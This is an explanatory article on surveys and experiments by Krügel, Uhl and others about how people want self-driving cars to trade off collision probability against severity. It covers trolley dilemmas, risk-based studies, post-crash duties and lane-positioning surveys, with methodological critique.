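# Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl on moral judgments about autonomous vehicles under risk

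## Crash dilemmas before 2021 and the objection that traffic is a matter of risk

Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl are researchers in Germany who study the ethics of autonomous vehicles (AVs), which drive themselves. They survey ordinary people about how an AV should spread small risks of an accident among road users. Their work grew out of the older question of whom an AV should hit when it cannot avoid hitting somebody.

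### From the trolley to the car

That older question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which the death of one person would save several. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man into its path. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) report that people tend to accept pulling the switch and to reject the push, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Thomson considered the trolley problem proper to be the task of explaining that difference.

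Writers on AVs borrowed the simpler switch case. They replaced the trolley with a car, the bystander with the car's pre-programmed software, and the track with a road that has no usable shoulder. The transport researcher Goodall (2016) gives a typical example in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. A child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, the car cannot stop in time, and it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. Goodall grants that such cases are useful for testing a proposed rule. For example, if a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, the rule "always maximise safety" would make it hit the rider with the helmet, which many people would find unfair.

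Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) turned these cases into survey research in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. They ran six online studies between June and November 2015 with US residents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first study (182 participants), 76% thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second (451 participants) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When the sacrifice saved a single pedestrian, 23% approved of it, and approval rose with the number saved.

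The third study (259 participants) asked people to imagine themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying such a car, on a scale from 1 to 100, was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. The fourth study (267 participants) found the same gap between moral approval and willingness to buy when people distributed 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as an algorithm for other people's cars, and 33 as one to buy.

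Bonnefon and colleagues described a social dilemma in which people approve of cars that sacrifice passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in cars that protect passengers. A law could in principle solve it, but in the fifth study (376 participants), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth (393 participants), the median likelihood of buying an AV fell from 59 without such regulation to 21 with it. The researchers warned that regulation might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Participants were stating intentions about a product that hardly anyone had used, and the researchers cautioned that the gap reflects the very beginning of a public debate and may not last.

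The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, used the method on a far larger scale. Volunteers visited a website, saw pictures of unavoidable accidents with two possible outcomes, and chose between them. Krügel (2024) summarises the design and results in his doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, which Uhl supervised. Each visitor saw 13 randomly assigned scenarios and could return as often as they liked. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the age, sex and number of the victims. The experiment collected almost 40 million judgments from 233 countries and territories.

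Respondents worldwide strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and younger people over older. Awad and colleagues grouped the countries statistically into three clusters: a Western one, mainly North America and Europe; an Eastern one of Far Eastern, Confucian and Islamic countries; and a Southern one of Central and South America together with French overseas territories. The clusters differed mostly in degree. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where the preference for humans over animals was not very strong. Awad and colleagues inferred that agreement on the ethics of AVs might be possible within a cluster but harder to reach between clusters. Because the respondents were self-selected volunteers, the sample is not representative of any country, despite its size.

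### Why critics thought the dilemmas unrealistic

Both projects used deterministic dilemmas, in which the outcome of every option is certain. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that a public discussion would also have to deal with expected risk. Their critics' main objection was that the dilemmas were deterministic.

Nyholm and Smids start from a case that looks just like a trolley problem. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for an AV with five passengers, which can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. The AV lacks information about the weight of the truck's load and about whether the truck driver will steer back or brake half a second before impact. It can only estimate how slippery the road is. The passengers' chances depend on their seat belts, age and health, and the pedestrian may step out of the way. The AV therefore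 has only rough probabilities for who would die, and Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about these is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. They add that many people who would reject killing the pedestrian for certain might accept exposing him to a 1% chance of death to save the five.

Few would dispute that real crashes involve uncertainty. Goodall makes the same point about the car's sensors. The software might assign a 90% probability to there being a pedestrian on the pavement, 70% to her running into the road, and 98% to the car's blind spot being clear. Whether people judge differently when probabilities are involved is an empirical question. Nyholm and Smids made a plausible guess that they do, but offered no survey evidence. Krügel and Uhl tested this in experiments published in 2022.

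A second objection is that trolley cases could hardly arise on a road. The philosopher Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, notes that such a case requires an unavoidable collision in which the car can still control whom it hits. If a general system failure causes the crash, the car probably cannot do so. If the car works and a pedestrian suddenly appears, there is time to choose at low speed, but a passenger who hits a wall will probably only be injured, so the choice is no longer one life against another. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, there is probably no room for a controlled manoeuvre.

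Himmelreich calls this a "tension" and concedes that it depends on engineering facts the paper cannot settle. In the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich says more bluntly that it "looks pretty impossible to me" for both conditions to hold at once. Himmelreich does not object to trolley cases for being rare, since rare events will happen with enough cars on the road, and the software must do something when they do.

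Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues that the dilemma can be solved by braking in a straight line. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but its grip is limited, and braking and steering both use it. A car that swerves must therefore brake less hard or risk a skid. If it brakes less hard, it hits at a higher speed, and one study that Davnall cites found a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h to be more than five times that at 30 km/h. If it skids, it may spin and strike something side-on. According to another of Davnall's sources, at an impact speed of 30 mph, 3% of drivers die in frontal impacts and 25% die when the impact is on their own side.

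To justify a swerve, the car would need reliable information that the people to the side were fewer or sturdier than those ahead, that they would stay where they were, and that the kerb and verge were safe to cross. Davnall thinks it can rarely have this information. The argument covers single-vehicle crashes. In Nyholm and Smids's case of an oncoming truck, where braking does little to reduce the force of the impact, Davnall claims only that an emergency stop is a policy worth considering.

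In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments that trolley cases are irrelevant. Two of these are that such cases will never happen and that they differ morally from real collisions.

### What engineers aim at

Most engineers had little patience with the debate from the start. According to Krügel, they object that no existing system could reliably choose between two bad outcomes in moving traffic, that sensor data always contain noise, and that time spent on such rare cases is wasted. They aim instead to avoid collisions by steering the car under control, which the technical literature calls the "ego-vehicle", clear of everything around it, which the literature calls "obstacles". This approach is sensible because a planner can estimate whether two paths will cross much more easily than it can estimate who will survive if they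 do.

The approach has a drawback, though, which Goodall illustrates with a scheme by the engineers Gerdes and Thornton. Their car gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If a car under such strict rules were probably going to hit another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping instead of braking and having a mild collision.

Goodall proposed keeping the ethical questions but applying them to different cases. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, had already described an AV standing in traffic as a distracted driver approaches from behind. The AV can avoid the collision by pulling into the next lane, but the other car may then hit a pedestrian. If the AV stays, it will be hit, though its occupants would probably survive. The later paper extends the argument to ordinary driving, where a car's position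 in its lane or its distance from a pedestrian always carries some risk for somebody. Human drivers make these choices by instinct, but in an AV somebody has to write them into software, and any imbalance in the risks is then repeated over millions of miles.

### Probability, severity and expected deaths

Three terms help explain how Krügel and Uhl build on this idea. Collision probability is the chance that a collision happens, whatever its consequences. Collision severity is how bad the collision would be, which their studies measure by the number of people killed. Expected deaths are the collision probability multiplied by the number of people who would die.

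In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a journal article that shares its main title with the dissertation, Krügel and Uhl (2024) describe a gap between two literatures. Research on crash dilemmas treats the collision as certain and discusses only its severity, while engineering research minimises the probability of a collision and leaves out severity, even though every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic changes both.

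Krügel gives the example of a car with a cycle lane on one side and oncoming traffic on the other. The closer it drives to the cycle lane, the more likely it is to hit a cyclist and the less likely it is to hit an oncoming car. To use invented numbers, suppose that the AV is empty, there is one cyclist on one side and a car with four people on the other, and any collision kills everyone involved.

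| Position of the AV | Collisions with the cyclist, per million trips | Collisions with the oncoming car, per million trips | All collisions | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Closer to the cycle lane | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

A car programmed to minimise collisions stays midway, but one programmed to minimise expected deaths moves towards the cycle lane and nearly doubles the risk to a cyclist who has not agreed to it. Goodall raises the same worry about a car that edges away from a large truck and towards a small car. This may reduce total harm, but it shifts risk from one party to another without anyone's consent.

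The objections to crash dilemmas are much weaker when applied to a car's choice of position within its lane. The car is fully under control, and the situation is not rare. The car has to drive somewhere in the lane, so it cannot avoid the choice, even by braking. One could still argue that the results of the older surveys apply, because some collisions are certain if the same situation occurs a million times. Krügel and Uhl reply that this argument neglects the trade-off between fewer collisions and less deadly ones.

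Krügel and Uhl slightly overstate the contrast between the two literatures. Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of pedestrians above objects is already a crude judgment of severity, and Krügel and Uhl cite patents from Google and Waymo that multiply the size of a harm by its probability. The contrast is more accurate as a description of what most academic work in either literature had optimised or surveyed.

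Expected deaths combine the probability and number of deaths in one figure, but they may not close the gap, as Krügel and Uhl illustrate with a small example. In one option, one person dies with probability 1/2. In the other, two people die with probability 1/3. The expected deaths are 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67, so the first option is better by that measure.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good and harm they produce, clearly prefers one certain death to two. But ranking gambles requires a further rule, and weighting each outcome by its probability is only one option. People who agree that fewer deaths are better can therefore still choose differently. Someone who wants the best chance that nobody dies will choose the risk to two people, because everyone then survives with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. Someone who mainly wants to rule out the worst result will choose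 the risk to one. This point goes back to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who also observes, as Krügel reports, that many people would give major disasters extra weight, which a strict calculation of expected utility forbids.

Engineers can estimate the probabilities, but they cannot determine from the estimates alone which rule to apply. Moral theory offers little guidance on this, so Krügel proposes asking the people who bear the risks. Some philosophers reject this approach.

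## Experiments of 2021 and 2022 that added probabilities to the dilemma

Surveys can test the critics' guess that people judge differently when outcomes are uncertain, though they cannot settle how much public opinion should count. Krügel and Uhl (2022) ran three such studies online in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*. They used stochastic trolley problems, in which at least one harm is only probable. They also asked whether people want an AV to minimize the probability of accidents or to balance an accident's probability against its severity.

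### From certain death to a 0.2% risk

The participants were 1,011 US residents recruited through CloudResearch Prime Panels, a service for online research. Each person took part in one study and judged one dilemma. Krügel describes the designs and main results in the dissertation.

Study 1 compared two versions of the switch case. In the standard version, where every death was certain, 92% of participants would sacrifice the single person to save the five. In the other version, the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way in time, and 91% would still do so.

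Study 2 again began with the standard case, then raised the group's chance of escape to 20%, 50% and 80%. The share of participants willing to sacrifice the single person fell gradually. At the last step, when the trolley had only a 20% chance of killing the five, 49% of participants would still divert it and kill the single person for certain.

Study 3 replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car approaching a point where the road narrows, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The probability of hitting the single worker was always 1.0%, while the probability of hitting the group was 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. When the two probabilities were equal, 90% of participants would put the single worker at risk. As in Study 2, this share fell gradually as the risk to the group decreased. It was 50% when that risk was 0.2%, according to *Automated vehicles and the morality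 of post-collision behavior* (Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe, 2021), which reused that case in its own survey.

The table adds the expected deaths at each step, which Krügel does not report. They are calculated here from the stated probabilities, on the assumption that a collision kills everyone on the side in question.

| Step | Study 2: group's risk of death | Study 2: expected deaths, group against single person | Study 3: group's risk of death | Study 3: expected deaths, group against single worker |
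|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 against 1 | 1.0% | 0.05 against 0.01 |
| 2 | 80% | 4 against 1 | 0.8% | 0.04 against 0.01 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.5 against 1 | 0.5% | 0.025 against 0.01 |
| 4 | 20% | 1 against 1 | 0.2% | 0.01 against 0.01 |

Study 3 essentially repeated Study 2 with every probability divided by 100. Krügel calls the answers "virtually identical", so participants seem to have compared the two risks and paid little attention to how large they were. In both studies, participants split evenly at the step where the expected deaths were equal.

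### What the even split can mean

Krügel and Uhl conclude that their participants favour "a balanced consideration of accident probability and severity". If participants had cared only about collision probability, they would have sent the vehicle towards the group as soon as the group was less likely to be hit. But about half still preferred to endanger the single person when that person was five times as likely to be hit. That share would have stayed at about 90% throughout, instead of falling, if participants had considered only the number of people at risk.

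The share of people who chose to steer towards the single person fell gradually before the tie in expected deaths, which suggests that people follow different principles, or the same one with different weights. If everyone minimised expected deaths, that share would have stayed high until the last step. But at the third step of Study 2, more people chose to steer towards the group than when the five were certain to die, even though steering towards the group would cause 2.5 expected deaths and steering towards the single person would cause one. The even split at the tie is therefore not proof that people minimise expected deaths.

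In Study 1, a person who strictly minimised collisions, or who wanted the best chance that nobody dies, would have steered towards the group, because a 99% chance of killing somebody is lower than 100%. Only 9% chose the group, compared with 8% when all the deaths were certain. Either almost nobody held these rules strictly, or people treated a 1% chance as no chance.

With only one answer per person, different patterns of preference can produce the same result. Suppose half the public would protect the group at any odds, and the other half would switch at various points as the group's risk falls. The share protecting the group at the last step would be about 50%. It would also be about 50% if everyone were indifferent at the tie and picked an option at random. To tell these patterns apart, a researcher would have to put all four steps to the same people.

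The location of the tie is also inexact. The three studies had ten groups of participants, with about 100 people in each if the groups were similar in size, so a share of 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. When Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe repeated the last step of Study 3 with about 200 people, 61% would put the single worker at risk. Chance could explain the difference, and so could a harder comprehension question, which only about half of the later participants answered correctly. The three researchers interpreted the 61% as a slight preference for avoiding rarer accidents with many deaths.

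### Does risk change the kind of judgment people make?

Krügel concludes from the three studies that people's moral judgments shift gradually as the odds change. Some critics of the trolley problem had assumed that judgments would jump as soon as risk was introduced. On Krügel's view, surveys that treat deaths as certain are still informative about AVs.

The studies support this for the switch case, but that case is an easy test. Nyholm and Smids had suggested that many people who reject a certain killing might accept a 1% risk of one. In Study 1, 92% accepted the certain killing, so at most 8% could move from rejecting to accepting. A case that most people reject under certainty, such as pushing the man from the footbridge, would have been a harder test. Similar survey answers also do not refute Nyholm and Smids's further claim that the reasoning is different.

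Two other research groups varied the probabilities, with different people at risk. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 1,638 people in total for *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*. In the first, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car. The car can brake hard and either stay in its lane or swerve, in which case it may hit a bystander on the pavement. Each option always puts one person at risk, so only the probabilities can make one option better than the other.

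The pedestrian's risk was 20%, 50% or 80%. The bystander's risk was either 50% or unknown, because the car's systems could not estimate it. According to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, published by Lab Manager as *To Crash or Swerve?*, no participant wanted the car to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's 50%. Mobility Lab reports that 66% wanted an AV to swerve and 75% wanted a human driver to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 80%.

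Stated probabilities therefore had a large influence here too. But when both risks were 50%, people found staying more acceptable than swerving, although the expected harm was equal. Meder and colleagues concluded that people regard braking in lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss. Mobility Lab overstated the finding as a preference for staying "even if more people will die", since no option in the experiment endangered more than one person.

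The default had most influence when the bystander's risk was unknown. About 70% then preferred to stay, and answers depended less on the pedestrian's risk. Kahl (2021) notes in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* that participants wanted an AV to stay even when the pedestrian's risk was 80% and the bystander's was unknown, but did not want a human driver to do the same. More of them also said that an AV should never swerve, whatever the odds.

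This is an important limit on Krügel and Uhl's conclusion, because they gave their participants exact probabilities. Meder and colleagues also found that people respond to exact probabilities, but without them, many people seem to follow a rule instead of calculating. A real car will have estimates of varying quality, so its situation lies somewhere between the two conditions.

A preference for defaults may also have affected Krügel and Uhl's own results. In the trolley cases, and in the road-worker case that Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe describe, the vehicle was heading for the group and had to change course to spare it. If some participants disliked any change of course, the even split at the last step understates how much the sample wanted to protect the five. Swapping the positions of the group and the single person would show the size of this effect.

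In their second experiment, Meder and colleagues told 766 people what the AV had done and whether it had hit anybody. If it had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to how people thought an AV should behave. If it had swerved, about 40% favoured swerving when it had hit nobody, but fewer than 20% when it had hit somebody. Krügel and Uhl asked only for judgments made before the outcome was known. A policy that people accept in advance could lose support after its first fatal swerve, even if the probabilities had favoured swerving.

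### When the respondent is in the car

Krügel and Uhl's car was empty, so their participants had no personal stake in the outcome. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, put the respondent in the driver's seat. Participants from Mechanical Turk programmed their own AV for a scenario in which five pedestrians step out in a tunnel. The AV could hit the pedestrians or the wall, and each option carried a stated risk of serious injury, including death. Participants then watched a simulation of the result. They believed that three other owners were facing the same choice, but a computer script supplied the others' decisions.

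| Experiment | People at risk | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Krügel and Uhl, Study 3 | Five road workers or one | 0.2% to 1.0% for the five, 1.0% for the one |
| Meder and colleagues, Experiment 1 | One pedestrian or one bystander | 20% to 80% for the pedestrian, 50% or unknown for the bystander |
| de Melo and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Five pedestrians or the respondent | 10%, 50% or 90% for each side |

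In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment (94 participants), the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk, which rose from 10% to 90%. Most people chose the wall, but fewer did so as the risk increased. In Krügel and Uhl's study, where the ratio of expected harm also stayed at five to one, the size of the risk made almost no difference. Self-interest is the obvious explanation, since de Melo's participants were in the car and Krügel and Uhl's were outside it, though the experiments also differ in the kind of harm and the range of probabilities.

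The second experiment (276 participants) varied the two risks separately. People were more willing to hit the wall when their own risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. In the third (111 participants), people could name the level of pedestrian risk above which the car should switch to the wall. This threshold rose with the driver's own risk but on average stayed below that risk.

An owner who only wanted to make an injury as unlikely as possible would switch when the pedestrians' risk exceeded the driver's. An owner who wanted to minimise the expected number of injured people would switch at a fifth of the driver's risk, because there are five pedestrians. With a driver's risk of 50%, these thresholds would be 50% and 10%. The actual averages were below 50%, so the number of pedestrians seems to have mattered even to people who were themselves in danger.

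However, the averages do not show how individuals respond. De Melo and colleagues assigned a threshold of 0 to people who always chose the wall and 100 to those who always chose the pedestrians. As the driver's risk rose, people tended to move from the first group to the second. The average can therefore change smoothly even if each person changes their mind abruptly. The same could be true of the gradual decline in Krügel and Uhl's studies, which shows how the public as a whole responds to risk but not how any one person does.

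Other people's choices also influenced participants. In the fourth experiment (200 participants), the driver's risk was always 90%. Some participants learned that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall when the pedestrians' risk was 50% or more, and others learned that few had. The first group chose the wall more often. People's judgments about risk thus depend partly on what they consider normal, and could change as AVs become familiar.

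### What the car does after a collision

Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe used the same road-worker case to study duties after an accident, which crash dilemmas leave out. Under Article 31 of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), as they summarise it, a driver must stop, warn other road users, contact the emergency services and help to establish who was responsible. They found no such duty in the rules for AVs, and a 2020 proposal would have exempted automated driving from Article 31 altogether.

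They surveyed 1,138 US residents between November 2020 and January 2021, and analysed the answers of the 612 who passed the comprehension question. All participants saw an empty AV with a 0.2% risk of killing five road workers if it kept its lane and a 1.0% risk of killing one if it changed lanes. One group learned nothing about what would happen after a crash. The other two learned that the car could detect a collision on one side only. It would stop, call the police and record the accident if it detected a collision, and otherwise drive on, but the victims would die in either case.

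| What the AV can detect | Share who would change lanes and endanger the single worker |
|---|---|
| No information | 61% |
| Only a collision with the five workers | 48% |
| Only a collision with the single worker | 72% |

The 24-percentage-point difference between the last two groups is large, given that the car's conduct after the crash could not help anyone it had hit. Avoiding a hit-and-run was part of the reason people were willing to shift a risk of death from one party to another. The researchers take this to mean that proper conduct after a crash has moral value of its own. They concede that participants may also have had a practical reason, such as the belief that accident records make later cars safer. Participants might also have suspected that a car that fails to notice a fatal collision is defective in other ways.

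Between 91% and 94% of participants said that AVs should take each of the three actions, and between 81% and 91% believed that AVs would. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a preference for a car with the feature, ratings averaged between 82 and 91. Willingness to pay for the equipment averaged between 65 and 71. These ratings do not measure how much money anyone would spend, and the researchers call the statements "purely hypothetical and abstract".

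The question arose in practice in October 2023, when, as Krügel recounts, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along as it drove to the side of the road. The regulatory gap of 2021 has since narrowed. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, and S&P Global reports that they require vehicles to carry data recording systems. A recorder covers one of the three actions in the survey, and only if the car detects that it has hit somebody.

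## Surveys of 2021 to 2025 on where a self-driving car should drive

The experiments published in 2022 gave people two options, one of which was to stay on course. A car in ordinary traffic can take many positions between the vehicles around it, so Krügel and Uhl designed a task that offers a range of positions. They first used it in a survey in Germany in December 2021, and *Scientific Reports* published the results in January 2024.

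### The slider task

Participants saw a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. By dragging the car or using the arrow keys, they could move it sideways to whichever of 99 positions they thought it should drive in. Krügel and Uhl told them that a collision was very unlikely but possible, and that the closer the yellow car drove to a vehicle, the more likely the two were to collide. The car could not hit both neighbours at once, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Red bars under the two neighbours showed the probability of hitting each. The total probability of a collision was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially towards either side.

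Every collision was fatal, so its severity depended only on the number of people in it. A systematic shift from the middle towards the neighbour with fewer people shows that people care about severity too. The yellow car started at a random position, which removes any advantage that staying on course may have had in the earlier experiments. Some people could still have chosen the middle just because it looks tidy.

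Each participant judged one of 29 traffic situations. In 24 of them, the yellow car was between two cars carrying one to five people each, and it was either empty or carried the participant. When the two cars held different numbers of people, Krügel and Uhl showed versions with the fuller car on the left and on the right. In the other five situations, a cyclist rode on the right and the yellow car was empty. About 100 participants judged each combination of road users.

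The survey company Cint matched the sample to the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state. According to a preprint that Krügel and Uhl released in May 2022, 4,104 people began the survey, which took about four and a half minutes, but only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly could continue. More than half were therefore excluded for misunderstanding the description they were given. The answers come from Germans who understood the task, and their views may differ from those of other Germans.

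### How far people moved the car

When each neighbouring car held one person, participants put the empty yellow car almost exactly in the middle. In every mirrored pair of situations with unequal numbers, they put it closer on average to the car with fewer people. Krügel and Uhl then estimated how its distance from the fuller car changed with the passenger ratio, the number of people in the fuller car divided by the number in the other. The distance grew by 2.17 steps per unit of the ratio when the yellow car was empty, and by 1.62 steps when the participant was aboard.

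Going from one person on each side to five against one raises the ratio by four units, which moves an empty car by about 9 of the 99 steps on average. The standard error of 0.63 gives a plausible range of roughly 4 to 14 steps. People clearly took the numbers into account, but they left most of the available room unused. They also disagreed a good deal. Judging by the model's reported fit, individual answers typically lay about 19 steps from the predicted position, twice the average shift. The average of 9 steps could come from many people moving the car a little or from a minority moving it a lot.

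In the preprint, the average position did not differ significantly from the exact middle in some situations, all of which had the fuller car on the right. Participants stayed between three and four steps closer to the fuller car when it was on the right than when it was on the left. Krügel and Uhl suggest that German drivers have internalised the emergency corridor, which they must form between the far-left lane and the lanes beside it. A general tendency to keep to the right would produce this pattern, and comparing mirrored situations cancels out that tendency.

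Krügel and Uhl also tested whether personal traits predicted the answers. Age, gender, having a driving licence and attitude to financial risk did not. Participants who solved a well-known reasoning puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball left about three more steps to the fuller car, but only when the yellow car was empty. The researchers took this as a sign that more reflective people make somewhat more utilitarian judgments. The evidence is weak because they tested eight characteristics in three sets of situations, and about one in 20 such tests will look significant by chance. If the effect is real, the control questions may have selected people who give more weight to numbers than the general public does.

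### The position with the fewest expected deaths

The survey cannot establish whether nine steps is too few or too many. The following calculation, which is not part of the German study, shows why.

Suppose that the probability of hitting a neighbour falls exponentially with distance at a rate k per step. In the middle, both probabilities equal p. If the car moves s steps away from the fuller car on the left, the probabilities become:

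- left: p × e^(−ks)
- right: p × e^(ks)

Their sum is lowest at s = 0, which matches the survey's description. With nL people on the left and nR on the right, and an empty yellow car, the expected deaths are:

p × (nL × e^(−ks) + nR × e^(ks))

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives nL × e^(−ks) = nR × e^(ks). The expected deaths on the two sides are then equal, and solving for s gives the best shift:

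s = ln(nL/nR) / (2k)

For five people against one, whatever the value of k, moving from the middle to the best position reduces expected deaths by about 25%, increases the number of collisions by about 34%, and makes the single person about 2.2 times as likely to be hit.

The number of steps, however, depends on k. Krügel and Uhl report that the probability grew exponentially but don't give the rate. The table shows three possible rates, each given as the number of steps towards a vehicle that doubles the probability of hitting it.

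| Steps that double the collision probability | Shift with the fewest expected deaths, five against one | How many times as bad as one death five deaths must seem, to explain a shift of 8.7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 steps | 20 |
| 7.5 | 8.7 steps | 5 |
| 15 | 17.4 steps | 2.2 |

The same answer could therefore mean that a participant gave large accidents far too much weight by the standard of expected deaths, exactly the right weight, or less than half the right weight. Knowing the rate that Krügel and Uhl programmed would only partly resolve this, because participants saw bars without figures. Two participants with the same values could choose different positions if one misjudged how quickly the bars grew. The experiments with road workers are more informative on this point because participants were told the probabilities.

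### Would people accept more risk for themselves?

When participants were aboard, every collision would have killed them, so the middle was the safest place for them, whoever sat in the neighbouring cars. They still moved away from it, and Krügel and Uhl conclude that "people are more altruistic in the risky than in the deterministic domain" and that the social dilemma of AVs may therefore be milder in everyday traffic. They compare this to a burning building, where a person may be more willing to rescue a child if there is some chance of surviving.

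Krügel and Uhl checked whether participants had realised they were increasing their own risk. They invited some back and showed them a situation with five people in the left car, one in the right, and the participant in between. Asked where a collision was least likely for themselves, 51 people placed the car at 49.5 on average, almost exactly in the middle. Another 57 compared two pictures, and 50 correctly chose the one with the car in the middle. In a final question without pictures, 99 of the 108 gave the right answer. Misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely explanation for the shift, at least among people who had already passed the control questions.

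It is harder to establish whether people accept as much risk when they are aboard as they would assign to an empty car. The slopes, 2.17 for the empty car and 1.62 with the participant aboard, did not differ significantly. But the difference of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.81, so the true slope with the participant aboard could be about two steps per unit lower than for the empty car, or about one step higher.

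This comparison also leaves the participant out of the death toll. With the participant aboard, hitting a car with two people kills three, and hitting a car with one person kills two. Someone who minimised expected deaths and counted their own life would shift less than they would for an empty car. With five people against one, the tolls are six deaths and two, and the formula gives a shift about a third smaller. The estimated slope was a quarter smaller, so the difference, even if real, would not have to reflect selfishness.

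Krügel and Uhl anticipated the problem and included situations with matching numbers of victims.

| Participant aboard: people in the neighbouring cars | Empty car: people in the neighbouring cars | Deaths in a collision on either side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 3 or 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 4 or 2 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 5 or 2 |

None of the three comparisons showed a significant difference (p > 0.42 in each). However, with about 100 people in each group and answers this scattered, each comparison has a margin of error of about five steps, which is large relative to an average shift of six or nine steps.

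The slopes in the matched situations are even less certain, because the ratio of deaths varies only between 1.5 and 2.5. They were 2.86 for the empty car and 1.17 with the participant aboard, with standard errors of 2.72 and 2.57. Neither differs significantly from zero, so these situations alone do not show that people responded to the ratio at all. The lack of a significant difference between the two groups does not prove that they behave alike. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference is negligible, and then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

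The firmer result is the slope of 1.62 across all situations with the participant aboard, which is clearly above zero. People who imagined themselves in the car accepted some extra risk to protect others, but only a little. If the collision probability doubles every 7.5 steps, moving 6.5 steps from the middle raises the passenger's own risk by about 18% and lowers the risk of hitting the fuller car by about 45%. If it doubles every 15 steps, the figures are about 5% and 26%. Near the middle, a passenger can greatly reduce the risk to the people in the fuller car while raising their own only slightly, although the risk to the person on the other side also rises.

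*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated driving. Planning software that accounted for everyone's risk greatly reduced the risk to other road users, with only a small increase in the AV's own risk, compared with software that accounted only for the AV.

In the crash dilemmas of Bonnefon and colleagues, by contrast, the passenger was certain to die. Their results may therefore differ from the German ones because of the size of the sacrifice rather than risk as such. In the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, fewer people chose to hit the wall as the danger to themselves rose, which is consistent with this explanation.

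The two surveys also measured different things. Bonnefon and colleagues found the social dilemma only when they moved from asking about moral approval to asking about buying. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, which is a moral question, and did not ask whether participants would buy or ride in a car that drove there. Their result is encouraging for anyone who wants AVs to protect others, but it does not show that the gap between approving and buying has closed.

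Findings on how selfish people are in crash dilemmas also differ. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked participants to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants' preferences depended strongly on their role, and they tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives. But Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found participants surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves in driving dilemmas. People therefore say they would act altruistically even in some situations where the risks are not small.

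In all these surveys, participants lose nothing by giving a generous answer. Krügel and Uhl acknowledge that their participants may not have identified with the passenger, and call for a study in which people lose money whenever "their" vehicle collides. Collisions in such a study would have to be far more likely than on a real road, or participants would hardly notice the risk of losing money. Losing money is also a poor substitute for losing a life, but the study would at least show whether people still move the car away from the middle when doing so could cost them money.

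### From Germany to eight countries

Krügel ended the dissertation by calling for international studies with these methods. One followed in January 2025. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports on almost 11,000 participants in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of only minimising the probability. The balance between the two hardly differed between countries, and Krügel and Uhl found no social dilemma in any of them.

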